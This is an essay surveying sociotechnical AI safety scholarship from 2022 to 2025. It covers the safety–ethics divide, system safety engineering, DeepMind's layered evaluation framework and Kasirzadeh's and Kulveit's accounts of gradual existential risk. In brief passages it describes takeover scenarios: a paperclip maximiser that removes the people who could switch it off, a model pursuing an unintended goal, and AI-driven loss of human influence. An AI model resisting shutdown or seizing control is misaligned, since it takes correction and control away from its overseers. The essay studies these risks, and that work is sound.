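# The sociotechnical turn in AI safety scholarship, 2022–2025

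## The criticism of technical AI safety and Lazar and Nelson's 2023 editorial

The sociotechnical turn in AI safety was a change in scholarship from about 2022 to 2025. A group of scholars argued that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe by examining the model alone, because the harm it causes depends on the people who use it, the organisations that deploy it and the economy around it. Their argument came out of a disagreement between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities.

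The AI safety community grew out of efforts to prevent accidents, loss of control and catastrophe from AI systems. Many of its members worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The AI ethics community is concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms of systems already in use. One of its main venues is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from FAccT and a sister conference with those of 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly dealt with risks from capabilities AI systems might develop. Both sets of papers raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility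 and weak governance.

The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" don't show clearly where one field ends and the other begins. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On this view, most of AI ethics counts as AI safety. But they argue that AI safety researchers and organisations often describe their field in ways that don't fit the simple view, and much of the criticism from AI ethics seems to object to this mismatch.

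### Parts that work in systems that fail

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work and shape its effects. Robertson, Hettinger and colleagues (2015), in *Sociotechnical approaches to workplace safety*, trace formal thinking about such systems to the 1950s. The car seatbelt is an everyday example. Engineers designed belts and crash-test dummies around the average male frame and assumed that everyone would get the same protection. Vallor and Luger (2023), in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, recall that women drivers and passengers died at far higher rates. The belts were not broken and would have passed an inspection against their specification.

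Engineers address this kind of problem through system safety, a branch of safety engineering that looks for hazards in the interactions of a whole system as well as in failures of its parts. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software accidents for some forty years, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are different properties. Firing a gun is safe in an empty desert and deadly in a crowded mall, though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Similarly, the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

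The older way of estimating risk starts from a system's components. If the system needs all *n* of them, component *i* works with probability *r*ᵢ, and failures are independent, then the system's reliability is the product *r*₁*r*₂…*r*ₙ. If every *r*ᵢ is 1, the product is 1, which suggests perfect safety even when the components' requirements are unsafe. Slides by Leveson on the Boeing 787 battery fires give an example. The software met all its requirements, but the aircraft shut down various electronics, including ventilation, and smoke could not escape the cabin.

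System safety analysts therefore begin with the hazards of the whole system and trace them to the behaviour of particular components. They cannot start from the components, because showing that each one is safe does not show that they will interact safely. The system also includes operators, managers and the social policies under which they act. This older engineering meaning of "safety" appeared in US policy before the present debate. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds it in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which asked for independent audits and counted discrimination among the harms to prevent.

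### The criticisms up to 2023

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is a natural paper for later writers on sociotechnical safety to cite, although it is not about AI safety. In it, Selbst and colleagues criticise their peers in fair machine learning, who try to build mathematical definitions of fairness into algorithms. Computer scientists habitually treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from this habit, and illustrates the most basic one with the risk scores that some US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

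A vendor of a tool that scores defendants' risk might guarantee that, at given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee covers a rule *f* that turns a score into a decision. But a judge makes the final decision, and may follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some groups than for others. That decision is *g*(*f*(*x*), *x*), where *x* is the defendant's case and *g* represents the judge. Limiting disparity in *f* does not limit disparity in *g*, so the designer has to model the judge to make any claim about fairness in that courtroom.

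*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites this work in support of treating AI systems as parts of larger systems of people and technologies, which extends an argument about fairness to safety. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness belongs to institutions such as courts, and that ascribing it to a tool alone is a category error. Their argument may not fully apply to safety, because some dangerous behaviour shows up in a tool on its own.

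They also point out that mathematics cannot settle the choice between rival definitions of fairness. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, ProPublica journalists complained that error rates differed between groups, while the score's makers replied that its accuracy was the same for all groups. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) raised this kind of objection against AI safety. They criticise value alignment, the project of building systems that learn what humans want and act on it. In computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns about from human behaviour.

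Dobbe and colleagues think this approach treats a question that people have yet to decide as a fact that has yet to be discovered. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where there is a standard the machine has not yet learned, from normative indeterminacy, where the people concerned have no agreed standard. They illustrate the difference with the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Perhaps there is an exact number and we don't know it, or perhaps there is no number until a community draws a line, in which case counting more carefully doesn't help. They take from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea of a hard choice, which is a choice between options that matter about equally but can't be ranked on a shared scale. When the options affect different people with unequal power, the choice is political, and a developer makes that choice by picking an objective function. They want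 developers to open channels through which affected people can object, and they want AI safety to treat deliberation as a goal in itself.

The same paper also criticises FAccT research, because the field's many definitions and tools for reducing bias do not settle what safety means over the life of a system, and because "fairness" means something different inside machine learning than it does outside. The criticism of AI safety also came partly from within, since Gilbert was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count among the AI safety organisations.

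Another criticism concerns engineering. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper whose newest references date from 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of the safety problems in a well-known 2016 list by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They put two car crashes under "safe exploration", the problem of limiting harm while a system learns. In one, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Press reports focused on the software, which had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, gave more weight to other facts: the operator had been looking at a phone, Uber's managers had the means to check on operators but "rarely did so", and the company had an "inadequate safety culture".

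The other crash killed a Tesla driver in Florida in May 2016, after Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The car had what AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, since the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment. This did not prevent the crash because the driver had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to take over. Investigators named that overreliance among the causes.

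The case under "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and when the programme closed, no physician had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe add that a heading like "negative side effects" covers what an AI agent does once it is running but omits the harms of building it, such as those to badly paid workers who label graphic material.

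Raji and Dobbe write that AI safety neglects engineering practice, such as specification, validation and maintenance. This is slightly narrower than the claim readers sometimes take from the paper, that the field ignores established safety engineering. Raji and Dobbe acknowledge the control theorists and assurance engineers who had joined the field, and it is *Hard Choices* that brings in Leveson. Because they chose cases to fit the headings, they can show that the list leaves things out, but not how often those things cause accidents. System safety is also difficult to apply to AI. One of its main hazard analysis methods assumes that analysts have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, note that this is doubtful for chatbots.

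The most heated criticism was about which AI risks get attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and many who worked on the effects of existing AI were angry. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) records their charge that talk of extinction draws money and regulators away from harms that are already happening, and helps to recruit staff for the companies that cause them. Vallor and Luger made the same point when the British government left supposedly low-risk systems out of its AI safety summit. They asked to whom these systems were "low risk" and added that "many human beings aren't safe from AI now."

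Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that if institutions cannot prevent discrimination by today's algorithms, they are in no position to trace and control the cascading risks of later ones. On this view, work on present harms also helps institutions prepare for later risks. This version of the criticism does not depend on competition for funding.

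Some on the safety side deny that the imbalance of resources exists. Others reply that if AI systems may one day escape human control, it is futile to deal only with algorithmic harms. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* suggests that the two sides differ mainly over how likely such an escape is, and that their quarrels over money and urgency follow from this. That seems right, and it explains why neither side could shame the other into changing its priorities. The piece also argues that both "camps" are caricatures and that many people fit neither.

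In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the people behind the arguments as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Four practices sustain it: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, doing research, and running prize competitions. A computer science student might join a campus group, read the forums, take a job at an AI company, and spend the evenings on papers posted to the forums. One of these, the Alignment Forum, restricts contributions to people its moderators consider experts and serves partly as a journal.

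Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as coherent and self-reinforcing, while Valenzuela and Harding warn that its relative homogeneity may keep outsiders out of the conversation. Outsiders' treatment of the community is also part of the history of this separation. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* quotes someone who says that voicing fears about uncontrollable AI got people "mocked and treated like a crazy person". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. This doesn't show whether the community's claims are true, but it does bear on how much outside checking they have had.

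### The editorial of July 2023

In the summer of 2023, large language models were spreading fast, and governments turned to AI safety researchers for advice. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning an international summit. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current products. On 14 July, *Science* published a one-page editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

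In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) note that people look to AI safety for answers about advanced AI, and that companies and governments are funding the field and setting its research priorities. They argue that the field's prevailing technical agenda is "inadequate to address critical questions" and conclude that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit" current and potential dangers.

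Data & Society, a research institute, summarises two questions that are left out: what accountability the companies developing AI owe, and how to govern a technology that may transform society. It reports that the proposed remedy is to consider wider social effects and the values of a diverse range of people with a stake in the outcome. Lazar describes the argument more mildly in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a notice on his laboratory's website, as a case against a "narrow technical approach" and for more work that places the risks of AI within the larger systems around it.

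Their description of where governments were looking soon proved accurate. In September the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, published a progress report. Vallor and Luger quoted its statements that "technical evaluations are critical" and that the government was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed". They agreed that the state needed such people but objected to treating their expertise as the whole of safety.

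### How much "only" can claim

The cases that critics had gathered by 2023 are good evidence that technical work is not sufficient. A risk score with a fairness guarantee, a car with a working override and a cancer adviser full of sound guidelines all served people badly. An adequate approach must therefore include something besides technical work, but the cases do not show that this other work would be sufficient alone, or how to divide £100 million between the two.

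The meaning of the editorial's phrase "only a sociotechnical approach" depends on what "sociotechnical" includes. Opening the Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar said that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. If the editorial uses the word in this sense, the phrase means that AI safety needs both, which is a stronger wording of the claim that technical work alone is insufficient. That claim was worth making while a government was hiring mainly for technical work.

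The phrase "truly limit" is harder to defend if it means that technical work alone limits nothing. A perception system that could tell a truck from the sky would have prevented the Florida crash without any change in how Tesla kept its drivers alert. Better driver monitoring might have prevented it too. Raji and Dobbe look beyond the perception failure because these cars were in effect being tested in public, so everyone should have expected them to fail somehow, and a safeguard that assumes failure protects against more than one bug. That is a good argument about where to put effort, but a better detector would still be valuable.

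Some technical researchers doubt that anyone holds the view the editorial criticizes. The dispute came up again in 2025, when Casper, writing from within the field, argued in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* that the field is full of people trained to solve well-posed technical problems, and that safety "is not a model property". Someone who works on technical alignment replied beneath the essay that practically every such researcher "these days" talks about governance and competitive races to the bottom, and asked whom Casper was arguing against. That may be fair for 2025, but it is weaker evidence about 2023, and researchers can talk about governance while their field trains and hires people for other work.

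A stronger reply, compatible with everything so far, is that somebody still has to get the system to comply, even if the company is accountable, the regulator is competent and the public has deliberated about what an AI agent may do. If the model has learned to pursue a goal that nobody intended, institutional decisions alone can't correct it. An institution can refuse to build or release the system, which is a real remedy and perhaps the only purely institutional one. But to know when to refuse, it needs tests of both the model and what happens around it. DeepMind's 2023 framework for safety evaluation was meant to organise these tests.

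Leveson's findings on software accidents are a weaker answer to this than they first appear. None of the hundreds of accidents she has studied came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. But programmers wrote that software to a specification, whereas developers train a modern AI model on data and cannot simply inspect it to see whether it has learned what they meant. AI accidents may therefore come from the kind of implementation failure that was absent from her cases. Her method also traces each hazard to the behaviour of some component, and an engineer then has to make that component behave as required.

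## DeepMind's 2023 framework for safety evaluation

On 19 October 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced a paper on how to test generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video. All thirteen authors worked at the company. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) base a testing plan on the complaint that Lazar and Nelson had made three months earlier. They call developers' existing model tests critical but insufficient. They adopt the principle from system safety that context determines whether a capability causes harm.

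DeepMind's framework sorts evaluations into three layers by what the evaluator studies: the AI system, the people who use it, or the society, economy and natural environment around it.

### What each layer tests

A capability evaluation tests what a model or its components do in isolation. Evaluators may look for false statements or stereotypes in a model's output, and may also examine its training data, safety filters or energy use. Human annotators can judge outputs against criteria. Benchmarks compare outputs with the known answers to a fixed set of tasks. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful output.

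Benchmarks require few enough resources that developers can run them throughout training. Such frequent use also makes them vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Even a flawless test of outputs cannot show whether anyone comes to harm, because that depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and where.

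A human interaction evaluation is a study of what happens to people when they use an AI system. Researchers can run behavioural experiments, for example to test whether human-like features lead people to trust a chatbot too much. They can also study how people use a particular application, sometimes in the hospital or police unit that has adopted it, or monitor activity on a platform after release. Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use, and monitoring rarely isolates a cause. A study with few participants can also miss a small effect that matters when millions of people use the system.

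A systemic impact evaluation is a study of an AI system's effects on society, the economy or the environment. One method is to release the system in stages or pilot it in a single institution. Another is an impact assessment, which may track indicators such as employment. Researchers can also forecast effects, for instance by comparing what AI can do with the tasks that make up a job. A pilot can mislead because one firm's gain may disappear once its competitors adopt the same tool. A forecast that AI can do much of a job does not show whether the worker will become more productive or be out of work.

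Weidinger and colleagues do not rank or order the layers. While a model is in development, one team can examine its training data, another can study how people come to believe false claims, and a third can look at the economic effects of a comparable technology. The boundaries between layers are also gradual. Red teaming is a capability evaluation when the testers record what the model does, and a human interaction evaluation when they record how much trouble they had misusing it.

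The framework also covers dangers that worry the AI safety community, such as hazardous biological information. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can produce this information. A human interaction evaluation might estimate how likely someone using the model as a laboratory assistant is to assemble a dangerous compound by accident. At the systemic layer, researchers could model how a new biological hazard might be distributed.

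### Misinformation at all three layers

The paper's appendix works through the example of misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators can test whether a model's statements are true, and some tools do this by checking them against Wikipedia or a database of facts. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it has learned by imitating human writing. Human annotators can check whether a source supports a statement, although the usual methods don't assess the source's quality.

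Because truth alone is a poor guide to harm, Weidinger and colleagues also propose measuring how credible an output is and how much it matters to society. A generated video of a cat scuba diving, for example, is false but unlikely to fool anyone. A fake video of police brutality might do most damage just before an election. Automated scores can estimate how closely generated images resemble real ones, but critics have found that these scores correlate poorly with people's perception of quality.

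At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether outputs deceive or persuade people. Participants might try to tell synthetic images from real ones, or report their views on a policy before and after reading generated text. Several studies the paper cites found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation produced by humans. Safeguards need this sort of test too. Earlier research found that labelling some content as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content, an effect that would be missed by checking only whether a system applies its labels correctly.

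At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media across a population or measure how much synthetic content people encounter. One study examined how a generative AI system affected the supply of human-written answers on the open web by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to the system.

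The case study ends with several measurements but no rule for combining them. A model might make few errors and still be highly persuasive when it does make one. Weidinger and colleagues note that factual mistakes matter more in a news application than in a creative writing tool, so someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable for each.

### The survey of existing tests

To learn which tests existed, Weidinger and colleagues and their reviewers listed every safety evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. An entry could be a dataset with a metric or a method such as red teaming, but someone had to have applied it to a generative AI system. The team coded each entry by its layer, by the type of output and by six areas of harm:

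- representation and toxicity, such as stereotypes and hateful content
- misinformation
- information and safety, such as leaks of private or hazardous information
- malicious use, such as fraud
- human autonomy and integrity, such as manipulation and overreliance
- socioeconomic and environmental harms

The DeepMind team found three gaps in safety evaluation. One was the coverage gap, meaning that some harms had few tests or none. Even the 83 evaluations the team found for representation harms covered only a small part of the problem. About 17% of them dealt with bias about binary gender and occupation, and several bias benchmarks tested only for bias about binary gender or skin colour, leaving out age, religion, disability and class.

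The context gap was that most evaluations covered the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. The multimodal gap concerned the type of output. Of the 83 representation evaluations, 60 covered only text, and 75% of all evaluations targeted text. Four dealt with audio and none with video. The researchers also expected problems with audio, because its training data would probably overrepresent some voices and dialects, which could make a system work worse for everyone else.

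This is partly because developers reuse old tests. Researchers built two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, to check whether a language model could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers then adopted them as general tests of bias. People who designed tests for image generators copied the focus on gender and occupation, so an early, narrow choice shaped what the field later meant by "bias".

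The team extended the review in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases and developers' documents up to 15 December 2023 and invited submissions through an online form. They gathered more than 200 evaluations, including 95 on representation and toxicity, but only four for audio and none for video. Most evaluations again tested models in isolation. Studies of people and society were more common for socioeconomic harms and threats to human autonomy, two of the areas with the fewest evaluations overall.

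These counts describe 2023 and need careful interpretation even for that year. The low number of systemic studies is partly to be expected, because a labour-market study takes longer than a benchmark and does not have to be repeated for every model. Rauh and colleagues also did not check the quality of the entries. The empty categories are stronger evidence, because evaluators who wanted to assess those harms had no ready-made test.

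### Measuring effects on society

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation according to who is best placed to do it. Companies that build models have the main responsibility for capability evaluations, and companies that turn models into products, often the same ones, are best placed to study users. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge and public data and can follow effects over long periods.

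Probably no one can measure an AI system's effect on society before its release, as Weidinger and colleagues largely concede. Researchers can anticipate such effects through forecasts and pilots, but can measure them only once enough people have used the system for long enough. The paper connects this problem to Collingridge's dilemma, in which later evaluation is more accurate but has less influence on the technology. Developers can soften the dilemma by updating software after release. Weidinger and colleagues also ask companies to monitor their systems, give people a way to seek redress, and be ready to suspend a system that proves harmful.

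Work on all three layers can start at once, but the best evidence about a model's effects on society comes last, which qualifies the claim that the layers have no order. When a company decides whether to release a model, it will have capability results, perhaps some user studies, and a forecast of the social effects.

Tracing an effect to one model is even harder. In a comparison like the Stack Overflow study, researchers can take the change in places where people had access and subtract the change in places where they didn't. If nothing else differed between the places, the remainder is the effect of access. This works best when one system dominates and some people cannot use it. Where people can choose between several similar models, the comparison is more likely to measure the effect of generative AI as a whole.

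Some effects have no single source even in principle. Weidinger and colleagues mention "algorithmic monocultures", where widespread use of similar systems makes knowledge and creative work more uniform. Withdrawing one model would change little if its users moved to another like it. Systemic evidence is therefore more useful to a government making rules for an industry than to a company deciding on a single release, which fits the paper's division of labour. Weidinger and colleagues admit that subtle harms may be hard to trace even in hindsight, citing the link between social media and teenage eating disorders.

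### Developers as their own assessors

Weidinger and colleagues, all employees of an AI developer, think developers should not set the terms of their own assessment alone. They say that evaluation "is never value-neutral", since somebody decides which harms to measure and what counts as safe enough. They want legitimate bodies to set safety thresholds, for example democratic institutions or deliberations that include the people affected. They also want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

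Even with more testing, people would still need to use judgement, because every evaluation is incomplete. Evaluators can't test for failures that nobody has imagined, and the makers of a general-purpose system don't know all the ways people will use it. Some tests would also do harm. For example, to compare how well a system works for different groups, evaluators may have to collect sensitive information about people who don't want to be counted.

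These are good answers, but the paper leaves much of their enforcement to companies. It recommends evaluations with "real consequences" and well-staffed teams separate from the developers, but a company can decline to provide either. Outsiders also depend on what developers disclose.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on how fully they reported evaluations of seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of data workers. A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers found the outside sources by searching for these topics.

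The trend within developers' own reports avoids this problem. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias also declined, although it recovered in the last quarter studied. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from model developers, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap on energy or labour, because only the companies have the figures.

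The study focuses on properties of models and excludes effects on people and society, so it cannot show whether the context gap has closed since 2023.

### Safety evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since begun to test for some of the harms that the 2023 survey found neglected, and they report the results in system cards published alongside their models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers conversations with people in distress, on which the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for responses to users with signs of psychosis or mania. Language models graded the answers against the company's policies. Although these tests concern human interaction, they are capability evaluations by the 2023 definition because no human participants took part.

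OpenAI also estimated from real use that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that its update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to mental health conversations by 65%. This monitoring belongs to the human interaction layer. It measures how the model answered people in distress, but not whether they got better or whether ChatGPT had contributed to their distress.

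Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a good argument for testing products as well as models. Anthropic found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and largely fixed the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the application gives the model. Other companies' products built on the same model would not automatically include those instructions.

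Recent cards also use longer and more realistic tests. Anthropic introduced multi-turn election-integrity tests for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests taken from real use. OpenAI acknowledged in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. All these tests still concern the model's behaviour. A literature review that Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, published in February 2026 found that technically focused assurance methods continue to miss effects on society, labour and the environment.

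Researchers have also turned to the quality of the measurements. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, draw lessons from aerospace, transport and drug testing. They want metrics that apply to real-world performance and are repeatedly refined, and established institutions to run evaluations. Raji had earlier criticised AI safety for neglecting engineering practice, so the paper joins two strands of the sociotechnical argument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, and that people with different perspectives should help define the concepts being measured.

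The problem they describe persists. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) draws on 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which AI systems did well on benchmarks but fell short in practice. It proposes measuring how sustained use of a system changes a person's own capabilities. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also treats model capability as a poor proxy for effects on people, because models with similar scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes.

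Studies that follow people over time are the natural remedy, but they can take longer than a model stays in use. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model that were released seven weeks apart. A year-long study of the first version's users would have outlasted that version.

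## Two accounts of slow existential catastrophe: Kasirzadeh and "Gradual Disempowerment"

Tests of a single model can easily miss effects that build up over years. Two papers, from 2024 and 2025, argue that such effects could end in an existential catastrophe even if no AI system sets out to seize power. They extend the sociotechnical argument to existential risk, the area of AI safety where the case for focusing on the model had seemed strongest.

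### Small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which she posted in January 2024 and later published in *Philosophical Studies*. Decisive risk is existential risk from a single abrupt, large-scale event. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over the world's resources and removes the people who might switch it off.

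Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up.

Kasirzadeh's account draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It begins with a perturbation, such as a fault in one AI model. The effects spread through connections in the system, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Effects from different sources then amplify each other. For example, a government may answer resistance to surveillance with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance. As this goes on, society becomes less able to correct itself, and past some threshold a small shock can tip it into a different state.

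Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack infrastructure. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

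Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have contained the damage. But a simultaneous attack on three continents is a large shock, so the scenario doesn't show how small a trigger could be.

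### Joining social and existential risk

Researchers usually separate social risks from existential ones by scale and by whether society could recover. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. On the accumulative view, manipulation and mass unemployment can be early stages of an existential catastrophe, so people who study them are also studying existential risk.

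Kasirzadeh goes further than Khlaaf, who argues that institutions that can't control today's algorithms won't control later ones. Kasirzadeh argues that present harms can themselves contribute to an existential catastrophe. She limits this claim to social harms that could weaken whole systems, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

Kasirzadeh proposes oversight in two parts. For decisive risk, she wants central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system as a whole. A central body that looked only for dangerous models could miss risks that arise when ordinary models are combined.

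Kasirzadeh considers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but the objection is about recovery, and the world economy recovered. The precedent for gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, after high-speed trading algorithms had spread through financial markets for years, one large sell order set off a chain of automated selling. In less than half an hour, US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. The crash shows that a slow build-up can end in sudden failure, but it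 is a poor precedent for permanent failure.

Connectedness weakens the comparison with earlier collapses in one way. When a past civilisation fell, others survived elsewhere, and people could rebuild with their help or knowledge. A global collapse might leave nobody outside it, which could make recovery much slower. But Kasirzadeh would need a further mechanism, such as a war that kills nearly everyone, to show that recovery would never come. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which doesn't require the collapse to be permanent. Most of her case for monitoring also holds for that version.

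The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity makes her model more realistic than the paperclip story, and that regulators can use the model to decide what to monitor. But a realistic model can still be impossible to use, and she acknowledges that researchers have yet to find reliable warning signs or validate models of the feedback involved. Her model would require tracing many effects at once, and DeepMind's researchers had already found it hard to trace a single social effect to a particular AI system.

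### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and three other researchers published in January 2025, describes a different route to catastrophe. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work they do in them. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
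2. People keep these systems aligned with their interests explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
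5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for example, and then use that influence to become wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit alignment, the less familiar idea, comes from institutions' dependence on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so companies prosper largely by making what people want to buy. People can afford to buy it because labour receives about 60% of income. States also depend on people, because a government that wants to do something cruel needs officials and soldiers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

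Taxation shows how the safeguard could disappear. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. If the state taxes all of it at 25%, it collects 25, of which 15 comes from workers. Now suppose AI does most of the work, so wages fall to 10 and profits rise to 90. The state still collects 25, but only 2.5 comes from workers, so it has much less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or willing to cooperate.

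Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives off income from a resource such as oil and so has less need to bargain with its people. Redistribution, the obvious remedy, would leave everyone dependent on the goodwill of a state that no longer needed them. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would still preserve people's spending power, and with it some influence over what companies make.

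The comparison with oil states is inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so political institutions can outlast a state's financial dependence on its workers. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and "Gradual Disempowerment" is about a future in which a state might not.

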